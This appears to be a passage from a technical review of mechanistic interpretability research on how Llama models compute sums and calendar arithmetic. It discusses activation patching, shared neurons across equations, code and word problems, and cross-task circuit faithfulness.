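The columns of $R$ are the chosen directions. The formula replaces the original activation's values along these directions with those of the second activation and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, with two numbers per activation instead of Llama's 4,096, let $h_o = (5, 0)$ and $h_c = (5, 10)$, and let the only direction be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Along this direction, $h_o$ has the value 3 and $h_c$ has the value 11. The patch adds the difference of 8 in that direction and gives $(9.8, 6.4)$. Both entries change because the quantity of interest is spread, or distributed, across them. The value at right angles to the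 chosen direction stays at -4.

The search keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes only $R$, in steps that make the predicted answer more likely. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of questions, all of which Llama answered correctly, and tested on 512 others. They allowed at most 8 directions for months and weekdays and at most 16 for hours and plain addition. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or interchange accuracy for short, is the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives exactly the predicted answer.

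In all four tasks, the important step took place in the MLP of layer 18, at the last position:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues summarise the accuracy for the inputs to the three calendar tasks as above 95%, although two of the six figures are slightly lower. Interchange accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points immediately after the MLP, when it is too late to change the month separately. This suggests that the MLP has begun to merge the month with the amount.

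The inputs to plain addition are harder to separate. Llama may have partly combined the two numbers before layer 18, or it may represent them in a way that a small set of directions can't separate. The answer is easy to isolate in both cases.

The calculation begins at layer 18, as Cheng and colleagues also found for short stories in the closely related Llama-3-8B. In the calendar questions, the amount arrives at the last position at layer 15 and the starting point a little later.

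High interchange accuracy alone doesn't establish that the tasks share a mechanism. DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted answers, and Feucht and colleagues trained them separately for each task. The directions for months might carry a representation of February that has nothing to do with the number 14. To rule this out, the researchers had to move activations from one task to another.

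### From equations to calendars and back

Feucht and colleagues combined the answer directions for plain addition with those for a calendar task, then copied activations along the combined set. They did no further training for the transfer, so they had not optimized the directions to make it succeed.

The researchers first copied activations from sums into calendar questions. An activation from "6+8=" should make Llama answer any question about months with "February", because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, these transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three tasks. For months, they worked about as well as Llama's unaltered calculation. The patched model did not answer "14", so later layers must have converted the copied sum into a month.

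In the opposite direction, they copied from questions about months into sums, which separates the two explanations more clearly. The sum should come out as 2 if layer 18 had produced only "February", or position 2 on a circle of months, and as 14 if it had produced an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of cases, Llama gave the ordinary sum or a number exactly 100 above it. Questions with the same month as their answer also gave different numbers. For March, the number could be 3 or 15, depending on whether the question passed the end of the year. The transfer never raised the probability of a month.

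Together, these transfers are the strongest evidence of reuse so far. Merullo and colleagues had shown that a mechanism from one task could work in another, but not that the model used it there. The transfer into sums reveals a result that Llama computed while answering the calendar question, and the transfer into calendar questions shows that the later layers can use such a result to choose a month.

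### The right sum and the wrong month

Feucht and colleagues applied the second transfer to questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "What month is twenty months after October?" October is month 10, so the sum is 30, and subtracting two full years leaves 6, which is June. When the researchers copied Llama's activation from this question into an equation, the output was the correct sum, 30.

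For months questions with wrong answers, the transfer revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions, roughly the same rate as for months questions overall. If the wrong answers came mainly from failed additions, this rate should have been much lower. The other 37% needn't all be failed additions, because the transfer itself sometimes fails.

The most likely source of these errors is therefore the conversion from sum to month. Llama's accuracy depends heavily on how many years it has to subtract:

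| Sum | Years to subtract | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | None | 100% |
| 13 to 24 | One | 68.1% |
| 25 to 36 | Two | 30.8% |

The transfers from equations support the same explanation. When Feucht and colleagues supplied the sum from a plain equation, Llama's errors closely matched those it made when it answered the calendar question normally. The errors became more common as the sum increased, even though Llama adds small numbers very reliably in equations. A fault in adding "twenty" to "October" could not explain these errors, because the sum came from the equation.

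This is a problem for the third gain in the 2021 proposal, that knowing the mechanism should help predict the output. Someone who knew only that Llama adds 10 and 20 correctly would predict "June" and be wrong. To predict the actual answer, they would also need to know how Llama converts 30 to a month, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. Llama often favours months at a regular distance from the right one, so an account of the conversion might predict many of its mistakes.

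The result also means that a model may compute the right sum in a word problem and still give the wrong answer. If we measured only accuracy, we would conclude that the model can't add in that setting, when the fault lies in what it does with the sum.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons responsible inside the layer-18 MLP. They scored each neuron by how much of the vector it writes lies along the answer directions that DAS had found, with 1 meaning all of it. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, using plain addition, and 28 neurons exceeded it, about 0.2% of those in the MLP.

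Sixteen neurons exceeded the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All were among the 28 addition neurons, except one in the hours task. The overlap is therefore 0.57 for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours. Random sets of 16 and 28 neurons from this MLP would usually share none.

The figures for months and weekdays understate the similarity. The neurons missing from those sets respond in waves with long periods, which help distinguish large numbers. Sums of months never exceed 36 and sums of weekdays never exceed 21, so these neurons are of little use there. The largest difference between the sets seems to come from the size of the numbers, not from a separate way of adding.

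To test whether the 28 neurons matter, the researchers set their activations to zero. They also did the reverse and set all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP to zero. In the calendar tasks shown here, the amount to add was at most one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in this MLP | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
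| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing these 28 neurons did much more harm than removing over 14,000 others. This is a stronger test than comparing them with 28 random neurons, whose removal would probably have had almost no effect. The rest of the model remained intact in both experiments, so the 28 neurons account for most of what one MLP contributes, while earlier layers bring in the inputs and later layers produce the answer. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28, so other parts of Llama must also contribute to the sum. When only the 28 remained in that MLP, most of the new errors in plain addition involved two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

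The researchers repeated the removal with other wordings, some of which resemble short word problems:

| Situation | Intact model | Only the 28 left in this MLP | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday some months from now | 50.8% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| A pregnant woman who will give birth in some months | 18.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% |
| A deadline some days from now | 40.8% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| A flight some hours from now | 39.5% | 20.3% | 23.0% |

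Removing the neurons lowered accuracy in every case, so they matter beyond the wording in which Feucht and colleagues found them. The wording often affected accuracy more than removing the neurons did. Llama answered 81% of the plain questions about months correctly but only 19% of those about the pregnancy, which require the same sums. Because accuracy on the pregnancy questions was already so low, its fall to 13% is only weak evidence that the neurons matter there. For the question about the flight, keeping only the 28 neurons lowered accuracy slightly more than removing them, so that wording must also depend on other neurons in the layer.

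### How the neurons compute a sum

Each of the 28 neurons responds in a wave with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, the same base-10 Fourier features that earlier studies found in plain addition. None has a period of 12, 7 or 24, which would match the cycles of months, weekdays or hours. A neuron with period 10 that responds to "seven hours after 06:00" responds similarly to "seven months after June" and to "seventeen hours after 16:00".

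Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the calculation circle by circle. Goodfire is an interpretability company that took part in the study, and this is the researchers' own post about the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation. For "six months after August", each group of neurons only has to find the remainder of 6 + 8 for its own period:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
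|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three rows fit 4, 14, 24 and 34 equally well. As months, these are April, February, December and October, so confusing them would give the wrong month. The period of 20 rules out 4 and 24 but not 34, which only longer periods can exclude.

The neurons in each group compute a remainder together. They write vectors that point in different directions on the same circle. Each neuron's activation sets the length of its vector, and the sum of the vectors points to roughly the right remainder.

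Llama's MLPs are better suited to this than the simple threshold units in the earlier example. A neuron in Llama has two keys instead of one, and its activation is

$$H = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that the MLP reads and $g$ and $u$ are the two keys. SiLU leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. The neuron can therefore multiply something it reads about one input by something it reads about the other. One neuron in the period-5 group, for instance, uses $g$ to detect hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and $u$ to detect amounts that leave a remainder of 1, such as six or eleven hours.

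On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divided their inputs in this way, but in plain addition both keys of every neuron responded to both numbers. The two tasks therefore share the neurons and their output, but the neurons don't respond to their inputs in exactly the same way. This may be because the two numbers are harder to separate before layer 18 in plain addition. The multiplication resembles the step that the Clock algorithm requires, but Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the neurons follow the Clock formulas.

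As in GPT-2-XL, the short periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. Two of the 28 neurons do this, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

### Steering the sum

If later layers read the sum from these circles, changing its position on them should change the month. Feucht and colleagues tested this with probes trained only on plain sums. For each period, one probe estimates the sine of the sum's position on the circle and another estimates the cosine. They then used the probes' directions to change the activation for a calendar question so that it encoded a new sum.

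Take "What month is four months after March?", where the sum is 7. To make Llama answer "June", they would set the sum to 6. That means moving from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and from 180° to 0° on the circle of period 2. For a target sum $n'$ and a period $T$, the new coordinates are

$$\left(\alpha\, r_T \cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \alpha\, r_T \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

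where $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre of the circle and $\alpha$ is a factor that enlarges it.

On average across prompts, this shifted the probability towards the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes were trained without calendar questions, so their success is further evidence that Llama represents the sum the same way in both settings.

But the researchers had to set $\alpha$ to 10. If the later layers relied only on the angles, turning each circle without enlarging it should have been enough. Other information in the residual stream probably still favoured the original sum, and the enlarged circles had to outweigh it. Results also varied greatly between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire acknowledges that this variation leaves the explanation incomplete. The transfers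 between equations and calendar questions are better evidence because they use activations at their natural strength.

### An extra 100 and a shifted week

When the researchers copied "six months after August" into an equation, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and 114 sometimes became the more likely answer. They suggest that Llama doesn't represent hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are always small.

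The periods support this explanation. All six divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The model must represent the hundreds some other way, and the copied activation may not contain that information. It could come instead from the equation that receives the activation, since that equation's own sum can be as high as 200. If so, the extra 100 should appear mainly when the original sum in that equation was above 100, which would be easy to check.

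More puzzlingly, when Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about weekdays into equations, the results were consistently 4 too high. They had expected Monday to count as 1, Tuesday as 2 and so on, but the results came out as if Monday were 5. In this numbering, Friday is 9, so three days after Friday is 12, and subtracting 7 gives 5, which is Monday. They then used this numbering to predict the effect of copying sums into questions about weekdays, and the predictions were reasonably accurate.

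Steering gave the most consistent results with a different numbering, in which Saturday is 0 and Monday is 2. The two numberings don't agree even if we ignore whole weeks. Llama may have learned several numberings from its training data, since the calendar has no standard first day. However, Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how it numbers the days. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%, so their importance doesn't depend on either numbering.

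All the results on calendars come from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that require subtraction, such as "What month is four months before July?" or how many months there are between July and September. They name both kinds as open cases, along with other cyclic concepts.

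## Whether equations, code and word problems use the same neurons, 2026

Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses one group of neurons for both sums and calendar questions, but they searched only one layer and tested only a few prompts that resembled stories. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues published the most direct test so far of the 2021 proposal. They gave Llama models calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems, and compared the neurons the models used to answer. In October, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano compared the connections between components instead (*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, 2026). Their results for word problems are harder to interpret.

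### One calculation in three formats

Naganna and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, which these models write as a single token. The researchers searched for neurons only on problems that the model had answered correctly. There were plenty of these for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication was harder, and accuracy depended heavily on the format:

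| Model | Equation | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

All three models multiplied most reliably in Python, and the smallest did better on word problems than on equations. A model can therefore fail on an equation even though it can do the same calculation in another format.

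For each format, Naganna and colleagues trained a classifier to read the answer from the residual stream at the last token. In all three formats, the classifier's accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, and at layers 18 and 14 in the smaller models. Because each format had its own classifier, the matching layers don't show that the model represents the answer the same way in each format. Testing that would require training a classifier on equations and running it on word problems.

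They then ranked the neurons in each layer separately for each format and compared the top of the three lists. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in all three lists divided by the number in at least one. Suppose each list has 100 neurons, 60 of them appear in all three, and the other 40 in each list appear nowhere else. The overlap is 60/180, or 0.33, even though 60% of each list is shared with the other two.

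The overlap was greatest for lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists included more neurons that mattered in only one format. Three random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 14,000 would share only 0.005 neurons on average, so chance cannot explain the overlap. The neurons with the largest effects on the answer tend to matter in all three formats.

### Keeping or removing the shared neurons

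To test whether the neurons that appeared in all three lists were enough to produce the answer, Naganna and colleagues kept only those neurons in the later MLPs and set the others in those MLPs to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, the model came close to its full performance with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Performance on multiplication and division improved more gradually as they kept more neurons.

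In the reverse experiment, removing only the shared neurons made performance fall rapidly on equations, code and word problems, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

This is good evidence that the later layers rely on the same neurons in all three formats. In both experiments, however, the researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact. The shared neurons are sufficient only once those parts of Llama have identified the numbers and the operation, such as 5, 3 and addition in the problem about Mia's apples, and brought this information to the last token.

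The finding that removing the shared neurons hurts performance on word problems is also unsurprising, because neurons had to rank highly on word problems to be included in the shared set. The 2021 proposal suggests a stricter test: select neurons using equations alone, then remove them while the model solves word problems. Given the large overlap, I would expect this to hurt performance too, but it would be a real prediction because word problems would not have been used to select the neurons.

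Random neurons are also a weak comparison, since most neurons in a layer hardly affect arithmetic. A more informative test would remove an equal number of neurons that matter greatly in code but not in stories. If the model's answers to stories then stayed the same, we could conclude that the shared neurons matter more for stories than other arithmetic neurons do.

### Repairing a failed equation

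Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They recorded the activations of the shared neurons in the solved version, copied them into the failed version and checked whether the answer was now correct. The main results for Llama-3-8B are:

| Operation | From code into a failed equation | From a word problem into a failed equation |
|---|---|---|
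| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% repaired | Over 97% repaired |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 80% to 85% |
| Division | Varies, and falls as more neurons are copied | About 90% |

For addition and subtraction, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer was enough. Copying those of random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues suggest that repairs from code became less reliable for division because the larger sets included neurons with code-specific activity, which interfered with the answer.

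They conclude from these repairs that failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The high repair rates are compatible with this but don't establish it.

One reason is that these results show that activations from a story can fix an equation, whereas the 2021 proposal concerns the use of an equation's mechanism in a story. Repairing a story with activations from an equation would be more relevant, but the results could also be misleading. Suppose a model answers 8 to the problem about Tom's apples because it added 5 and 3 instead of subtracting. Copying late activations from "5 - 3 =" might change the answer to 2, even though the model added correctly and its mistake was choosing the wrong operation.

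More seriously, the copied activations may contain the answer itself. Suppose a model answers 226 - 68 with 158 in a story but 168 in an equation. A neuron that raises the logits of numbers from 130 to 160 might fire strongly in the story and only weakly in the equation. Copying its activation from the story into the equation would favour 158 over 168, because the neuron writes to the residual stream in the same direction in both. This would work even if the model had reached 158 in the story by an entirely different method.

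There are good reasons to suspect this happens. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish neurons that directly promote a result from neurons that provide information for later layers. Naganna and colleagues matched the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B to partial rules inside the calculation. In each format, about three quarters or more of the matches concerned the sum, such as its size or last digit, and the rest concerned the numbers being added. If the late neurons start at layer 19, they start where a classifier can already read the answer more than half the time. Feucht and colleagues located the step that combines the inputs at layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so many of the copied activations may come after the most important part of the calculation.

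Feucht and colleagues' transfers were more informative because the answers to calendar questions are months, so a 14 in the equation showed that the model had reached "February" through an ordinary sum. A story and an equation that both end in 158 give no such clue about how the model got the answer.

The control with random neurons shows that copying just any set of activations doesn't repair the equation. A mismatched control, which copies activations from a solved problem with a different answer, can also rule out a general boost to all numbers. But it can't distinguish between neurons that restore the calculation and neurons that only supply its result, because activations from the wrong problem should fail to repair the equation in both cases.

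To tell these explanations apart, researchers could copy only the activations that carry one of the two numbers, such as the 7 from a story that requires 7 + 4, and use them to replace the 5 in "5 + 3 =". If the later neurons then calculated with the copied number, the model would answer 10, the sum of 7 and 3. Neither original problem has that answer, so it could not have been copied over from the story.

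### Whether the neurons follow the same rules

Two formats could use the same neurons but activate them under different conditions. Naganna and colleagues checked for this by assigning each shared neuron, separately in each format, to one or more families of partial rules. For example, a neuron that fires for sums between 150 and 180 belongs to the family of result ranges.

The paper reports three measures of whether a neuron belongs to the same families in equations, code and word problems. An exact match requires the same families in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, 30.6% of neurons met this standard, averaged across the four operations. Pairwise similarity compares two formats at a time and gives partial credit. For example, a neuron that belongs to two families in equations and to the same two plus a third in code scores 2/3. Pairwise similarity averaged 0.75. Three-way similarity gives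 partial credit across all three formats at once and averaged 0.64.

To find out how much agreement to expect by chance, they shuffled the assignments among the neurons within each format. In this comparison, the similarities for addition and division are somewhat lower than those behind the average of 0.75:

| Operation | Exact match | Exact match by chance | Pairwise similarity | Similarity by chance |
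|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

All the differences from chance are statistically significant. Multiplication has the highest similarity, but that similarity is also the closest to what chance would produce. The evidence is strongest for addition, where more than half the neurons keep exactly the same assignment.

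A neuron can follow different rules in equations and stories and still stay in the same family. For example, it might respond to results divisible by 5 in equations and to results divisible by 8 in stories. Both rules belong to the family of result remainders, so the match would count as exact even though the neuron responds to different sums.

Part of the agreement may also come from how the researchers classify neurons. In Nikankin and colleagues' procedure, which Naganna and colleagues follow, a neuron that directly promotes a result gets its label partly from the numbers it promotes. Those numbers are the same in every format because the neuron's value vector is fixed. If Naganna and colleagues kept this step, some similarity between formats was guaranteed, even for neurons that fire differently in stories and equations. Shuffling the labels between neurons does not remove this effect.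 A comparison based only on when each neuron fires would avoid the problem.

Many shared neurons also fit none of the families. In Llama-3-8B, 190 of the 784 shared addition neurons received no label. These neurons affect the answer too, but we don't know whether they do the same thing in each format.

### From neurons to connections

A model has to read a word problem before the neurons in its late layers can contribute to the answer. Kisako and colleagues looked for circuits throughout each model, including the attention heads that move information between tokens. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

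Their circuits consist of *edges*, connections that each carry the output of one component to a later one. Each component is an attention head or a whole MLP. A component can take input from all earlier ones, so even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

To estimate how much each edge matters, they used a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, had introduced as an improvement on attribution patching. Ordinary attribution patching measures the slope of the output at a single point and can miss an edge whose effect has levelled off there. The newer method averages the slope over several blends of the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$:

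$$s_{i\to j} = (h_i(x)-h_i(\tilde{x})) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \nabla_{h_j}\, m\left(\tilde{x}+\tfrac{k}{T}(x-\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of the first component, and the gradient measures how sensitive the measure $m$ is to changes at the second. For arithmetic, $m$ is a logit difference. Kisako and colleagues used five blends and, in their main analysis, kept the top 2.5% of edges for each task.

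They then measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which shows how well the circuit for one task works on another. To test a spelling circuit on a sum, for example, they run the model on the sum and leave the edges in the spelling circuit alone. All other edges carry activations from a different, corrupted sum. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that survives:

$$F(A,B)=\frac{m_{A\leftarrow B}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

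In the example, $A$ is the sum and $B$ is the spelling task. Only the list of edges to keep moves from one task to the other. No activations are copied, which avoids the problem that a copied activation may already contain the answer.

Hanna and colleagues reasoned that if a model solves two tasks by the same mechanism, each task's circuit should work on the other. They also showed why counting shared components is not enough to establish this. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for naming a thing's category and a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.20 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to include edges that other tasks need.

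### Digits, number words and spelling

Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts for each. Two tasks required the same calculations in different notation, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". A third used the same expressions but asked only for their spelled-out form. The tasks also included word problems and several tests of language, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

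The table gives cross-task faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B. Each row shows how one circuit performed on four tasks:

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in number words | Word problems | Spelling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Sums in number words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
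| "Is" or "are" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The circuits for digits and number words are nearly interchangeable. On sums written in digits, the number-word circuit scores 0.52 and the digit circuit scores 0.58. The two do about equally well in Qwen3-8B, but the gap is wider in Gemma-2-2B, where the number-word circuit scores 0.26 and the digit circuit 0.41.

These scores are high for a pair of different tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports medians of only 0.01 to 0.14 for pairs of distinct tasks, although it used other models and tasks. In Kisako and colleagues' study, even the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" scores 0.23 on digits, so some of the transfer must come from edges that serve many purposes.

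Kisako and colleagues' charts divide each score by the score of the task's own circuit. This makes tasks easier to compare but can make weak results look stronger. The digit circuit preserves only 0.58 of the logit difference for digits, so 2.5% of edges is not enough for these sums. Dividing by 0.58 raises the spelling circuit's score from 0.41 to 0.71.

Spelling out an expression uses a substantially different circuit from calculating it. The digit circuit scores 0.46 on spelling, while the spelling circuit scores 0.98. The instruction therefore affects the circuit more than the notation does. Reading the same expression is not enough to produce the same circuit, which supports the idea that the digit and number-word circuits have arithmetic in common.

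Counting individual units gives weaker evidence that formats share neurons. de Varda and colleagues found an overlap of 0.145 between the most important MLP units for digits and for English number words. Unlike Naganna and colleagues, they included problems that the models got wrong, and the models made far more mistakes with number words than with digits.

### Word problems in the middle

Kisako and colleagues describe the word-problem circuit as intermediate between calculation and spelling. The circuit for digits preserves 0.60 of the logit difference on word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. On its own, this would look like evidence that the model reuses arithmetic. But the spelling circuit, which requires no calculation, preserves 0.69. The two circuits score within 0.1 of each other on word problems in all five models:

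| Model | Digit circuit on word problems | Spelling circuit on word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The transfer from digits to word problems is little evidence specifically for a shared calculation. It may come from something else all three tasks have in common, such as finding numbers in the prompt. The spelling task mostly tests whether a model can find numbers, because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. To start spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", a model only has to find the 2 and write "two".

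Circuit size may matter too. In another analysis, Kisako and colleagues replaced the fixed-size circuits with the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits then worked less well on other tasks. The researchers suggest that the fixed-size versions had included edges that spelling does not need.

The comparison with word problems is also weak because the models usually got these problems wrong. The problems came from GSM-Plus, a set of altered versions of the multi-step GSM8K problems, and the models had to answer without writing out their steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.4% and Qwen3-8B solved 36.8%. On sums written in digits, they scored 96.0% and 90.8%.

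A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when the model answers incorrectly. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and the answer to a version with different numbers is 27. A model can favour 18 over 27 but still answer 20. A circuit that preserves this preference will score highly, although it preserves part of a failed attempt. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge the low accuracy on word problems, which they use only as a side comparison because their main question doesn't depend on them. Problems with one operation, such as the one about Mia's apples, would be a fairer test.

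### Which operation comes first

For an expression with three numbers, such as "6 + 2 * 5", a model may have to determine which operation comes first, in this case the multiplication. If the model calculates step by step, one might expect the circuit for naming the first step to be part of the circuit for calculating the answer.

Kisako and colleagues tested models on the prompt "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is". In the corrupted version, "6 * 2 + 5", the correct answer changes from "2 * 5" to "6 * 2". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 99.8% of the time, but it seems to use a different circuit for precedence than for sums in digits. The precedence circuit scores 0.29 on those sums, while a circuit for naming categories scores 0.34. The digit circuit scores 0.43 on precedence, but the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" scores nearly as well, at 0.40.

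Some of this apparent transfer from grammar comes from scoring only the first token, here a choice between 2 and 6. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse on precedence.

Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate without first working out an expression's structure, perhaps by processing several terms at once or relying on partial rules. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-14B seems to skip the intermediate result in some expressions. However, naming the first step is a different task from carrying it out, and Llama may use one circuit to follow the order of operations and another to describe it. Similarly, GPT-2's greater-than circuit worked in sentences about wars but not in a sentence that stated the comparison outright.

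### Why the two results can both hold

Naganna and colleagues found largely shared neurons, while Kisako and colleagues found that word problems were about as close to spelling as to arithmetic. These results are compatible because the two teams counted different things.

Suppose the 5 and the 3 reach the same late MLP in both an equation and a story, through heads A and B in the equation and through heads C and D in the story. The same neurons then add them, and the result leaves the MLP along the same three edges. The neuron overlap is 1. Each circuit has five edges, two into the MLP and three out of it, so the circuits share three of seven distinct edges, an overlap of 0.43. Naganna and colleagues would find a shared calculation, while Kisako and colleagues would find two partly different circuits.

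Llama may need additional connections before the calculation when a sum is part of a story, even if it uses the same late neurons as for bare sums. There is some evidence for this, since the sparse route that Mamidanna and colleagues found for bare sums failed on a short story.

Two tasks can also use the same edges but different neurons, because Kisako and colleagues treated each MLP as a single component. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the same neurons add both digits and number words.

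A poor cross-task score can also make two tasks look more separate than they are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, circuits found on either of two tasks alone were not faithful to both, but a circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two was. One circuit can therefore serve both tasks even if searching on either task alone doesn't find it. This doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism, since the mixed circuit might contain two separate ones.

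The two teams also used different problems. Naganna and colleagues selected calculations that the model solved, while most of Kisako and colleagues' word problems required several steps and were too hard for the model. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same one-step problems, all of which the model can solve. If equations and stories differ mainly in how the numbers reach the calculation, their edges should differ in the early and middle layers and become much more similar from about layer 18 onwards.

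## What shared components do and do not prove, 2024 to 2026

Naganna and colleagues looked for shared neurons and Kisako and colleagues for shared connections, because a model that reuses its addition mechanism in stories should use the same parts there. But shared parts don't prove that the mechanism is reused, because two tasks can share parts that the model needs for almost everything, or parts that do different things in each task.

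### Parts that matter for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured how much a circuit reveals about its own task. They studied five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the two-name task, picking an object's colour from labelled options, and answering two sets of school science questions.

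For each task, they scored every unit on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit was the set of units kept on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

*Consistency* is the share of a single prompt's list that the task's circuit covers, averaged over prompts. The *specificity gap* is how much more damage removing a task's own circuit does than removing another task's. If removing the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowered it by 35 points on average, the gap would be 25 points.

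| Units | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When the units were heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit therefore hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Removing random heads and MLPs did much less damage on most tasks. A comparison with random units alone would have correctly shown that each circuit was important for its task, but might have missed that it was about as important for the other five.

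MLPs are the main reason. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLPs, and each prompt's list could hold 70 units. On addition, nearly all 28 MLPs were on the list for every prompt, so an MLP shared by two tasks is very little evidence that they share a calculation.

Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani also took the heads and MLPs that were on the list for every prompt, and separated those that two tasks shared from those that only one used. When the units that only addition used were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In every other task, the shared units mattered most. Addition seems to have some parts of its own even at this coarse level. Removing the same parts while the model solves word problems would be a good test of reuse, but none of the six tasks used word problems.

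The low consistency of neurons is weaker evidence against reuse than it appears. If models add using partial rules, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 should matter only for those sums, so the important neurons will differ between sums even if the mechanism is the same. The lists may also have included many neurons with negligible effects, since 10% of Llama-3.2-3B's neurons is about 23,000. But neurons were much less consistent than heads and MLPs at every list length, so long lists can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also used sparse features, similar to those Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude. Consistency on addition was 41% for these features and 4% for neurons, so different sums may have more in common than the lists of neurons suggest.

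### A baseline from unrelated tasks

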